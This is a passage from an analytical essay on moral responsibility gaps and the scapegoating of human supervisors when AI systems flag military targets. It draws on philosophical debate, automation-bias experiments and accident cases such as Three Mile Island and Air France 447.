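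Simpson and Müller compare autonomous weapons to a bridge. Engineers must design it to withstand certain loads and weather, contractors must build it to that standard, and drivers must respect the weight limit. If the bridge collapses because one of them failed to do so, that person is responsible. But if a once-in-a-century storm destroys it, and the authorities had reasonably decided that protection against such a storm would cost too much, perhaps nobody is responsible. Simpson and Müller call the minimum reliability that a system must achieve its tolerance level. If a weapon meets a justified tolerance level and everyone has taken the necessary precautions, they regard a wrongful death as an accident.

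Suppose the ministry justifiably tolerates 20 wrong flags in every 1,000. If the analyst did her job properly and approved one of those 20, she is no more to blame than the bridge's engineer is for the storm. That covers the hidden fault case. But if the real figure is 50, somebody has failed to meet the standard, and it may be impossible to tell which 30 of the 50 mistakes are the extra ones. Simpson and Müller can explain why somebody is at fault for the system as a whole, but the dead man's relatives may never learn whether that fault caused his death.

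In the three-minute case, the analyst did her part, and the ministry's responsibility depends largely on what it assumed when it set the time limit. If it counted on analysts to catch most of the bad flags but gave them too little time to do so, it is like an engineer who knowingly used the wrong wind speeds.

The comparison with a bridge is limited because the people who cross a bridge also benefit from it, while a civilian near a target bears the risk of a system that serves the other side. It is hard to see who would negotiate a fair failure rate on that civilian's behalf. An enemy can also change its behaviour, which makes a failure rate measured in tests less reliable. Kneer and Christen point out that people may blame a careful supervisor even when the mistake was within the permitted limit. Anyone who accepts responsibility gaps for the sake of wider benefits may also have to weigh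 this injustice.

Patrick Taylor Smith defends autonomous weapons more modestly, arguing that human soldiers already cause deaths for which nobody is accountable, so a commander who sends out a machine is not creating a new kind of problem. This weakens the case for treating autonomous weapons as uniquely wrong, but it would not excuse an army for choosing a weapon that made such deaths much more common.

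### Whether a gap has to be a problem

Peter Königs argued in 2022 that responsibility gaps may exist but "we need not be too concerned about them". He thinks anyone whose negligence, recklessness or malice led a system to cause harm is clearly to blame, however autonomous the system was. Gaps can therefore arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. This helps him answer the worry that people will stop taking care if nobody is responsible, because anyone who stops taking care becomes responsible.

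Champagne replies that Königs's position, that responsibility gaps exist but are not a problem, contradicts itself. Champagne thinks "responsibility gap" is like "calamity", which by definition refers to something bad, and unlike "hurricane", since a hurricane far out at sea may trouble nobody. Champagne argues that we value being able to hold people responsible, partly because it deters them from doing harm, so being unable to do so must be bad. If Matthias had called the gap "the responsibility problem", nobody could have said that it existed but was not a problem.

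This does not settle much, because Königs had already considered such a definition and said that if a gap had to be a problem, he would deny that there are any. Champagne would count that as progress, but Königs's advice would stay the same.

Champagne's more substantial objection is that, for reasons like Sparrow's, we can blame neither the robot nor its manufacturer after the event. He therefore thinks we must put pressure on manufacturers before they release such robots, perhaps by making them accept responsibility in advance. To show how autonomy affects blame, he recalls the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys who can change direction in flight. He asks whether we could fairly blame a police officer if one of these bullets changed course on its own. The example seems to support Königs. If the officer knew the bullets could do this, it was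 reckless to fire them, and the department was reckless to issue them.

Champagne also says that only autonomy in a strict sense, resembling free will, creates a gap, and that nobody has yet built a robot that has it. His defence of the gap therefore does not cover the analyst's software. If Königs is right, the ministry should not look for someone to punish in the hidden fault case. The three-minute case involves no gap if whoever wrote the procedure was careless.

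### Relief from tragic choices

John Danaher, who had earlier warned about retribution gaps, argued in 2022 that we should welcome some responsibility gaps. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which moral considerations conflict and every option leaves something wrong, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. People facing such a choice may deceive themselves that there was no real conflict, or choose and live with the burden. They may also leave the decision to someone else, who then bears the burden instead. Because a machine would not bear that burden, Danaher thinks it could be better to let machines make some of these choices and accept that nobody is fully responsible for them.

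Danaher's argument applies only to tragic choices. The analyst's system made a factual error when it mistook a civilian for a combatant, and sparing someone a hard decision does not make the error more acceptable in either case. Even when a choice is tragic, delegating it to a machine relieves the person who would have made it but leaves the victims without someone who can answer to them. Requiring human approval also defeats the purpose of delegating, because an analyst who has to sign off on the machine's decision keeps the burden that Danaher wanted to remove, possibly without the time or information to make the decision her own.

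### Control gaps and too many responsible people

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist and describe the problem as one of risk. They argue that harm caused by an autonomous machine is sometimes blameless, in which case no blame is missing. When blame is appropriate, it is indirect and belongs to people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. In their view, the important question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. If it isn't, there is what they call a control gap, meaning that the machine does not control its behaviour as well as it should.

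On this view, the death in the hidden fault case may be blameless if the overall risk was acceptable. The three-minute case is more serious because a check that catches few mistakes barely reduces the risk, even though a person approves every strike. This shifts attention from the person at the screen to those who could have made the system safer. It may disappoint the dead man's family, who want to know about one death rather than the average risk.

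Whether to allow a weapon is a separate question from who is to blame for the harm it causes. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) would prohibit weapons that operate without human supervision, but thinks some weapons that a person can stop may be acceptable under restrictive conditions. If Hindriks and Veluwenkamp are right about risk, one of those conditions should be that the person can make the weapon safer.

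Maximilian Kiener thinks AI often leaves us with too many responsible people rather than too few. He calls this responsibility abundance, and thinks the difficulty is how to deal with it in practice. This fits the three-minute case well, since the vendor, the ministry and the commander may all share responsibility with the analyst. Their shares need not add up to a fixed total, so discovering that the ministry was at fault does not automatically reduce the blame the analyst deserves. But she is the easiest to identify, and she may end up with nearly all the blame if the others are hard to reach. Abundance is less convincing in the hidden fault case, where everyone took proper care. Many people may plausibly owe the family an explanation, but it is much less plausible that many deserve blame.

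### Where the dispute is about words

Some of these disagreements would disappear if everyone used the same terms. Köhler calls the death in the hidden fault case an accident, Königs might call it a harmless gap, and Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call it blameless harm. All of them would advise the ministry not to blame anyone. Veluwenkamp has since argued, in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), that the existing definitions of a responsibility gap are defective and that philosophers should replace the idea with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

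Oimann and Tollon think the dispute rests on a more basic disagreement about whether being responsible comes before holding people responsible, or the reverse. They examined seven writers' views on this question. Sparrow and Heather Roff, the two who believe in gaps, put being responsible first. Himmelreich does too, although he denies the gap, so he and Sparrow can argue about the same question, whether commanders have enough control. Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh put our practices of holding people responsible first and see no gap. Oimann and Tollon found no one who put these practices first and believed in gaps, and they conclude that many of these writers talk past each other.

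The sample is small, and some of the sorting is debatable. Oimann and Tollon count Danaher among the sceptics about responsibility gaps, but Kneer and Christen read the same work as building on the argument that such gaps exist. The basic point is still useful. Tigard and Sparrow can both be right when Tigard says there is no gap because we can demand explanations and Sparrow says there is one because nobody deserves punishment.

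Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on what the terms meant. Himmelreich and Köhler could accept every fact about the hidden fault case and still disagree about the moral question of whether a commander who takes a reasonable risk is responsible for the resulting death. In the three-minute case, however, most of these philosophers could agree about who is to blame once they knew the facts about the analyst's work.

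## What a supervisor can know and change

Whether the analyst deserves blame for approving a civilian's classification as a combatant depends on what she could have found out and done about it. Engineers and psychologists studied this problem in factories and cockpits long before armies used AI to choose targets.

### The work that automation leaves

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described how designers of industrial plants automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, usually watching for faults and taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over is harder than the old job because the plant is already behaving strangely, yet the operator now has less practice. Manual skills fade without use, and so does knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people gain by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the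 time relied on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later staff would not have this experience.

After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention to a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installs a computer because it decides better and faster than a person, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

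The analyst has the advantage that nothing happens to a flagged man until she approves the flag, so she does not have to notice a rare fault in a stream of normal readings. But the loss of practice affects her too. If she has only ever confirmed or rejected flags, she may not have learned what a doubtful case looks like, as analysts did when they built cases from intercepted calls and photographs. She also gets little feedback, since she may never hear whether a man who was killed was a combatant.

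French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, extend the point to moral judgement. They draw on Aristotle's view that people become good by habit, and argue that soldiers who leave decisions to machines will lose the ability to make ethical ones, which they call ethical deskilling. The argument is plausible, but they do not support it with measurements.

### What a flag is worth

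A supervisor may learn little from a flag. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system screens 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are combatants. It flags 90 per cent of the combatants and 1 per cent of everyone else. That makes 900 correct flags and 990 incorrect ones, so only 47.6 per cent of the flags are correct. The incorrect flags outnumber the correct ones because non-combatants outnumber combatants 99 to 1.

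The vendor could still truthfully say that the system classifies 98.9 per cent of people correctly. An analyst who knew only that figure might reasonably assume that nearly every flag was right. But how often a flag is right also depends on how common combatants are where the army uses the system. If only 100 of the 100,000 people were combatants and the system performed equally well, a flag would be right about 8 per cent of the time. To judge how likely a flag is to be right, the analyst needs to know both error rates and roughly how common combatants are. She cannot work these out from her screen because it doesn't show the people the system did not flag, including the 100 combatants it missed in the original example.

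The number of flags limits the time she can spend on each. Reviewing all 1,890 would take one person 10.5 hours at 20 seconds each, 94.5 hours at three minutes each, and 945 hours, or almost 24 working weeks, at 30 minutes each. Whoever sets the number of analysts and the deadline for giving the commander results therefore largely determines how carefully analysts can review each flag.

The table shows what different kinds of review would achieve.

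| What the reviewer does | Combatants approved | Others approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every flag | 900 | 990 | 52.4% |
| Rejects half of all flags at random | 450 | 495 | 52.4% |
| Rejects half of the false flags and no correct ones | 900 | 495 | 35.5% |
| Rejects nine in ten false flags and no correct ones | 900 | 99 | 9.9% |

Rejecting more flags does not make the approvals more reliable unless the reviewer can tell the false flags from the correct ones. To do that, she needs evidence the system did not use, or a better understanding of the evidence it did use. A reviewer who catches half of the mistakes and never rejects a real combatant is doing well, but 495 of her 1,395 approvals are still wrong.

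This reviewer can be almost certain that she will approve flags on some civilians, yet she may have no reason to doubt any particular one of the 495. Some philosophers consider this general foresight enough for responsibility, but she could act on it only by refusing every flag. A commander or ministry with the same knowledge could raise the threshold for a flag, hire more analysts or stop using the system.

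*Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (Enemark, 2025) discusses armed drones that would fly beside a fighter jet, perhaps five to a jet, under its pilot's supervision. Enemark argues that the pilot has meaningful control only if he can override the AI in time to prevent harm. If the drones quickly produced a list of targets during a battle, he might overlook a civilian aircraft on it. People in such situations may feel they have no choice but to trust the machine, and Enemark describes this trust as "forced and therefore false". It differs from a psychological bias because a supervisor with no time and no other evidence may accept the output even if she knows it may be wrong.

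### Deferring to the machine

People also defer to machines when they could check the machine's output. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, where a person follows the machine's advice despite evidence against it.

French and Lindsay describe an example of each from flight simulators. In a study by Linda Skitka and colleagues in the 1990s, people with an automated aid noticed 59 per cent of the problems that the aid failed to announce, while people without one noticed 97 per cent. The researchers had told participants that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments could not. In a small NASA study from 1992, an electronic checklist advised crews to shut down one engine, although the instruments showed worse damage to the other. Three-quarters of the crews with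 this checklist shut down the engine it recommended, compared with a quarter of those with a paper checklist.

Real disasters are harder to classify. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. French and Lindsay attribute this to automation bias, writing that the ship's Aegis system identified the airliner as a fighter and the crew believed it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew rejected its output. If they are right, the crew made the opposite mistake.

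An aid can improve people's decisions overall even if it sometimes misleads them. Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, gave 100 people a simulated command task in which they had ten seconds to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to attack it. Working alone, they chose correctly about 83 per cent of the time. With an aid that was right 80 per cent of the time, they chose correctly about 89 per cent of the time, although they did worse when its advice was wrong. Participants could click a button to check the advice. Of the two groups compared, which had different variants of a gene, the one that coped better with wrong advice also checked more often.

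Relying on the aid was therefore a sensible policy for these participants, even though it caused some mistakes. If the analyst's system is similarly useful, one wrong approval is weak evidence that she was careless.

The most alarming results come from two drone simulations, with 135 and 423 participants, in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and they then decided whether to fire a missile. Participants were warned when the robot was introduced that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs, but they did not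 know that its opinions were random.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. Their accuracy on the trials where it disagreed fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second. The loss over all trials was roughly half as large, because the robot disagreed on only half of them and people almost never changed their answer when it agreed.

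These participants may have behaved reasonably. They had only a brief memory to weigh against the opinion of a robot they believed could analyse images, and no feedback that might have revealed how useless it was. In the first experiment, those who changed their answer had started out less confident (about 49 on a scale of 100) than those who did not (about 66). The analyst in the three-minute case, who has no other evidence, is in a similar position. The comparison is limited because the participants were not soldiers or analysts, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task did not resemble real military procedures. They also did not test a human adviser, so their results cannot show that people trust machines more than colleagues.

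In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice that supposedly came from either an AI or a human analyst. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. The survey compared different people and did not track how individuals changed as they learned. If individuals do follow the same pattern, a short introduction to AI could make a supervisor trust it more without making her better at finding its mistakes.

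Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft by the shape of its wings and tail, and could change their answer after receiving advice. In the easier trials, they could tell from the picture whether the advice was right. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. These figures include trials with correct advice. For trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

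Even the public's rate is far below those in Holbrook's experiments. The two tasks differed in many ways, but one likely reason is that participants in the aircraft study could look at the evidence, while those in the drone study could only try to remember it. This supports judging a supervisor partly by the evidence she could see on her screen.

Supervisors can also trust a system too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues recorded it in about 45 per cent of trials in both groups, but this figure is probably too high. They counted a trial as aversion whenever the advice was correct and the participant did not switch answers. They say they included only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of trials is close to the total for all easy rounds with AI advice, so many participants may not have switched because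 they were already right.

None of these experiments shows how people respond to a working AI system from 2026. The "AI" in the aircraft studies was a label on advice the researchers controlled, and Holbrook's robot answered at random. A more accurate system would give bad advice less often, but people might be less likely to notice when it did. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently very accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

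### Advice on moral questions

Some of a supervisor's decisions involve moral judgements, such as how much risk to civilians is acceptable. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied whether an AI adviser could influence these decisions too. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked on command exercises with an assistant, which was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then considered five options in an imaginary war. These ranged from letting all the soldiers die to save all the civilians, with six million deaths in total, to letting all the civilians die to save all the soldiers, with four million.

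The cadets made a choice and then received written advice from their assistant to minimise total deaths. Thirty of the 62 changed their answer. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. About half of the 30 returned to their original answer. Advice from the robot had almost the same effect as advice from the human assistant.

The study had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds simply because they had to think again. The dilemma was also much more abstract than a decision about one suspect. Still, at most 8 per cent of the cadets said they were just following the assistant. The others gave reasons such as the total number of deaths or the fact that soldiers had signed up to fight. If the advice did influence them, they had adopted the assistant's reasons as their own.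 An investigator who asks a supervisor why she approved a strike may therefore hear a sincere and sensible explanation that originally came from the AI.

### What might help

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) draws on incidents involving Tesla cars, airliners and military air defences to recommend better training, design and procedures. The evidence on training is mixed. Parasuraman and colleagues, summarising earlier research, wrote that neither expertise nor urging people to be accountable reduces automation bias. The West Point results are more encouraging, and the study suggests that the cadets' training may explain them.

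But that study could not isolate the effect of training. West Point selects its students, and the public had answered the survey three years earlier. The cadets also did better in the practice rounds, getting 77 per cent correct against the public's 52 per cent. They still made fewer errors after adjustment for practice scores and background in AI, so something else about them seems to matter. Background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which is a reason to doubt that lessons about AI made the difference.

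The cadets made better use of information about the adviser's reliability than the public did. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of trials when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still being tested. The public changed their answers about equally often in both cases. A trained supervisor may therefore benefit from an honest account of how well a system has performed, but she depends on the vendor and the ministry to provide it.

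Changes to the screen may help too. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about an output and verify it independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. Holbrook and colleagues suggest "cognitive forcing", making people think before they see the AI's answer or showing it only if they ask. This reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. However, Holbrook's participants gave an answer before they heard from the robot, and most abandoned it when the robot disagreed. Thinking first may not help much if people have no evidence to recheck.

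Independent checking also takes time. In the illustration, each extra minute per flag adds 31.5 hours of work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. Bainbridge's own suggestions would also take time. Bainbridge suggested that operators should regularly run the plant by hand or practise on a simulator, and that if they have to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, it should work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient. Bainbridge added that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene in them.

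French and Lindsay would limit AI to generating options from which people choose. That would keep people in practice at making decisions, although they might not have time to check the options when decisions are rushed. Enemark considers a more drastic remedy, brain-computer interfaces that would help pilots keep up with their drones. He rejects it because it could undermine a captured pilot's protected status and the pilot's moral agency, which was the reason for wanting human control.

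### Oversight as a reason to adopt a system

Policies often allow an agency to use a risky system on the condition that a person oversees it. In a 2022 article on government algorithms, Ben Green argued that if people cannot do this effectively, the condition offers little protection but legitimises the system by making it seem safe enough to adopt.

The strength of this argument depends on the conditions of review. Most participants in the aircraft study rejected wrong advice when they could see the aircraft, so requiring human approval would do some good there. It would do much less good when an analyst has 20 seconds and sees only a flag. Yet in the illustration, a ministry could truthfully say that a person had approved each of the 1,395 targets, including the 495 who were not combatants.

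Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. They propose several layers of oversight. One person can correct or stop individual outputs, others monitor the system's performance over time and can retrain or redesign it, and compliance officers enforce legal and contractual rules.

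This is a framework rather than an experiment, but it addresses a problem that analysts could not solve by being more careful. An analyst who reviews one flag at a time, and seldom learns what happened afterwards, cannot discover that half of the flags are wrong. Someone who compares many flags with later evidence might discover this and, with the authority to change the threshold or suspend the system, could prevent many more deaths than the analyst could. If the ministry gives nobody that job, the analyst's approval remains the only check, even if she cannot realistically find most of the mistakes.

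## How blame moves to the supervisor

Suppose the analyst's approval was the only real check on the system, and the man she approved as a target turns out to have been a civilian. His family, reporters and a parliamentary committee want to know who is to blame. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, explains why they may blame someone even if nobody deserves it.

### The wish to punish

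Danaher's first premise is that when an agent causes a moral harm, people want to punish that agent, or somebody they think is responsible for the agent. He offers three kinds of evidence. People readily see events as the work of an agent, even when there isn't one. In experiments, they punish those who break a group's rules, even when doing so leaves them worse off. They mostly base the punishment on how serious the wrong was and how blameworthy the wrongdoer was, rather than on what would deter or reform anyone.

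The second premise is that robots will cause more harm as they do more things without human control. It follows that people will want to punish the robots, or the manufacturers and programmers behind them. The fourth step is that these will often be the wrong targets. Danaher thinks people deserve punishment only if they intended a harm or were reckless or grossly negligent, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. Like Matthias and Sparrow, he argues that neither a learning machine nor its programmers will usually be to blame for what it does. He adds that any blame the programmers deserve is slight and spread over a large team. Danaher concludes that the spread of robots will create retribution gaps, in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it.

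Danaher admits that a strict believer in deserved punishment may see no gap here, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. But people still want to punish someone, and they may punish a person who does not deserve it, or others may exploit their desire to punish. Danaher calls this risk moral scapegoating.

His evidence does not quite establish the first premise. If people fit punishment to blameworthiness, they should stop wanting to punish once they learn that nobody was to blame. Scapegoating therefore needs something more, such as people judging before they have the facts. Kraaijeveld's *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) tries to undermine the authority of the intuitions themselves. Even if that succeeds, it will not protect an analyst whom people already want to punish.

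Danaher was writing about everyday robots rather than weapons. He says remotely piloted drones create no responsibility gap, because the people controlling them are responsible. He might say the same about the analyst's software, which has no effect until she approves a flag. But her formal control makes her an obvious target for blame from people who do not know how little she could find out.

Kneer and Christen divide Danaher's concept of moral scapegoating into blame that people misplace by accident and blame that they shift on purpose. A newspaper reader who sees the analyst's name on the approval but has never heard of the three-minute limit may sincerely blame the wrong person. A ministry spokesman who knows about the limit but mentions only her name is deliberately shifting the blame to her. People can also misplace blame by being too lenient, and the same reader may fail to blame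 the official who set the limit.

### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the human operator in an accident involving automation to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when a larger system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term covers both accidental and deliberate blame.

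Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically and backup pumps started, as designed. But a relief valve jammed open and let cooling water escape. Workers had also left valves on the backup pipes closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the reactor's water level and inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

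Newspapers relied on statements from the plant's managers, the governor's office and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and mostly blamed human error. The operators had made the accident much worse, but the managers had known about trouble with the clogged pipe for weeks and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. They had also told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves. A presidential commission described these wider problems but wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

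The second case is the crash of Air France Flight 447 from Brazil to France in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measured the plane's airspeed, so the autopilot switched off and the flight computer stopped preventing manoeuvres that could cause a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although the way to recover from a stall is to push it down. The plane eventually reached such a steep angle that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The controls also didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

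French investigators criticised the crew's responses, but also their training and the feedback from the aircraft's systems. American news outlets focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this plane. Elish contrasts this with a 1986 newspaper article about an earlier Airbus, in which an expert promised that its computers would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

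Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, and her evidence about blame comes mainly from headlines and official reports. The cases show how operators can end up with the blame, but not how often this happens or who deserved it. An MIT Technology Review article on her work distinguishes who deserves the blame from who gets it, and says that Elish mainly studies the second question.

She also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician quickly typed a certain wrong series of commands, the machine delivered a dose but indicated that it had not, so the technician gave another. A *New York Times* headline attributed the error to a "Computer Mistake". Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators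 had found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians also had no sign that anything was wrong, except when patients felt pain. One case cannot show which difference mattered more, but both suggest that supervisors are most at risk of blame when the news breaks quickly and they seem to have had a chance to prevent the harm.

### Why the nearest person attracts blame

The analyst did seem to have that chance. Her approval came shortly before the strike, and without it the man would probably have lived. The three-minute limit may have been just as necessary to his death, but officials set it months earlier for every flag, so her act is easier to picture and to connect with him. Commentators on Three Mile Island reasoned the same way. One journalist said in a 1999 documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not intervened. That is true only if we take as given everything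 the managers and designers had done.

The supervisor's formal power to refuse also makes her look more in control than she was. American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the final authority over it, and Elish says courts have consistently upheld this, although computers now do much of the flying. In 2015, Tesla proposed that drivers confirm each automatic lane change by clicking the turn signal. The click shows that a person agreed to the lane change, even if the driver is not watching the road and the click therefore does little for safety.

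The analyst has a job title, and the system probably records her decisions under her name. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), Filler distinguishes this traceability from accountability, which requires a person to answer for what happened. He thinks good logs can help investigators hold commanders to account, which is true if the logs also record the commanders' decisions. A log of every click will contain much more evidence about the analyst than about the meeting at which a vendor persuaded the ministry that three minutes was enough.

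An inquiry can make matters worse if it looks only for departures from procedure. Elish points out that under certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, the only malfunction under the rules is the pilot's. In the three-minute case, the analyst followed the procedure, so an inquiry of this kind would find nothing wrong and would clear both her and the officials who wrote the procedure. If she had skipped one page of the file, the inquiry would find only that, even if the page contained nothing about the man.

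Safety engineers have long advised against ending an accident investigation at the operator's mistake. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this advice to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They explain that accidents can happen even when every part of a system works as specified, because of how the parts interact. Investigators should generally assume that operators acted in good faith and used the information they had as well as they could.

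This approach need not excuse everyone, even though managers and designers are parts of the system too. Kroll and colleagues also argue that people often knew about the dangers before major disasters and did not act. Some people at NASA and its contractors, for instance, knew about the risk that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. A manager who ignores a known danger meets the knowledge condition for blame much more clearly than an operator who has never heard of it.

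### Who gains when blame stops there

Elish writes that a moral crumple zone protects "the integrity of the technological system" at the operator's expense. A system has no interests of its own, so this protection benefits the people who make it, buy it or depend on it. If the public blames the analyst, the vendor can keep selling its software unchanged, and the commander can keep up the pace of strikes. The ministry can retrain or dismiss one analyst, which costs far less than hiring enough people to spend half an hour on each flag. The public gets a quick and simple answer, but the next analyst still has only three minutes to review each flag.

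People can benefit from misplaced blame without having steered it. At Three Mile Island, the managers and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission hid the extent of the damage from the public, and their statements shaped the news coverage. That makes it plausible that someone steered the blame towards the operators, but Elish does not show that anyone meant to.

People who keep operators uninformed can also make it easier to scapegoat them after an accident, even without intending to. Kroll and colleagues say that Boeing, under business pressure, suppressed safety work on a new subsystem in its 737 MAX aircraft and did not tell pilots how it differed from an earlier version. Pilots who do not know what a system does are more likely to make mistakes for which others can later blame them.

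### A supervisor who is partly at fault

Supervisors can still deserve blame. Elish accepts that the Air France pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was looking down. Some reports said she may have been streaming video on her phone. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. If the driver was watching video, she deserved blame for that, but she had not written the software or turned off the automatic braking.

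Suppose the analyst had ten minutes rather than three, and carelessly failed to open a photograph that would have raised doubts about the flag. She deserves some blame, but people who treat her as though she had knowingly sent a civilian to his death are still scapegoating her, because they blame her for more than she did.

They might instead blame her as much as she deserves, but ignore a vendor that hid the system's error rate. This is not scapegoating in the strict sense, because the blame is not excessive. She could still complain of unequal treatment, and the man's family would have reason to object that the vendor escaped blame. Ignoring the vendor may also lead to scapegoating, because people who think a death calls for severe blame, and see only one person at fault, may exaggerate her fault until it seems as serious as the death.

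### Blaming the machine

People also excuse themselves by blaming the machine. The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury calls this "moral outsourcing". Filler describes a military version as a "moral car wash", in which commanders pass a decision through layers of computation, confidence scores and formal checks, and come to feel that the system authorised the killing and that they did not choose it. Senior leaders can then claim they lacked knowledge or control, which in his view dilutes responsibility at the top and concentrates accountability further down the hierarchy.

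Filler calls the algorithm in such cases a "synthetic scapegoat". The phrase is figurative, since blame cannot wrong a machine. Scapegoating the algorithm wrongs the victims, when those who deserve blame escape it, and any junior staff who are blamed instead. Danaher similarly worries that a company might make its robots look human to avoid blame itself, citing research in which people held robots more responsible the more human they looked. He adds that a military drone has no real need to look human, which makes this trick less likely in war.

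The worry is much older than current AI. In *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, Schwarz draws on the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote in 1956 about computers that make decisions for people. Anders thought modern people were ashamed of being less perfect than the machines they made, which he called "Promethean shame". He thought this shame tempted them to hand difficult decisions to "electronic conscience automatons" and disclaim responsibility for them. His diagnosis is philosophical and isn't evidence about how officers behave, but it adds a motive that Filler's account mostly leaves out. People may hand over decisions because they sincerely think the machine is better at making them, not just because they want an excuse.

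Schwarz applies the idea to an "ethical governor" that Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam proposed for armed robots. This software would compare a planned attack with the laws of war and the rules for the mission, and tell the operator whether it permitted the robot to fire. If it did not, the operator and a colleague could override it by entering a key. Arkin and Ulam intended this to keep a person responsible. Schwarz objects that if the software misidentified a soldier who was laying down his weapon, it could not flag the error, and the operator would see too little of the situation to notice it.

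If the operator fired with permission and killed that soldier, he could say that the software had approved the attack. But he would still be officially responsible, which is why Schwarz calls him a moral crumple zone. A minister could use both defences by telling a committee that the software had passed its tests and that a trained operator had made the final decision.

### Whether scapegoating requires a gap

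The same arrangement can produce both a responsibility gap and a scapegoat. When a ministry divides a decision among a vendor, a commander and an analyst, each of them may know or control too little to deserve blame for the result. But if the ministry also requires the analyst to sign the final decision, she will look responsible. In the hidden fault case, where everyone took proper care, nobody deserves blame, so anyone blamed for the man's death is a scapegoat.

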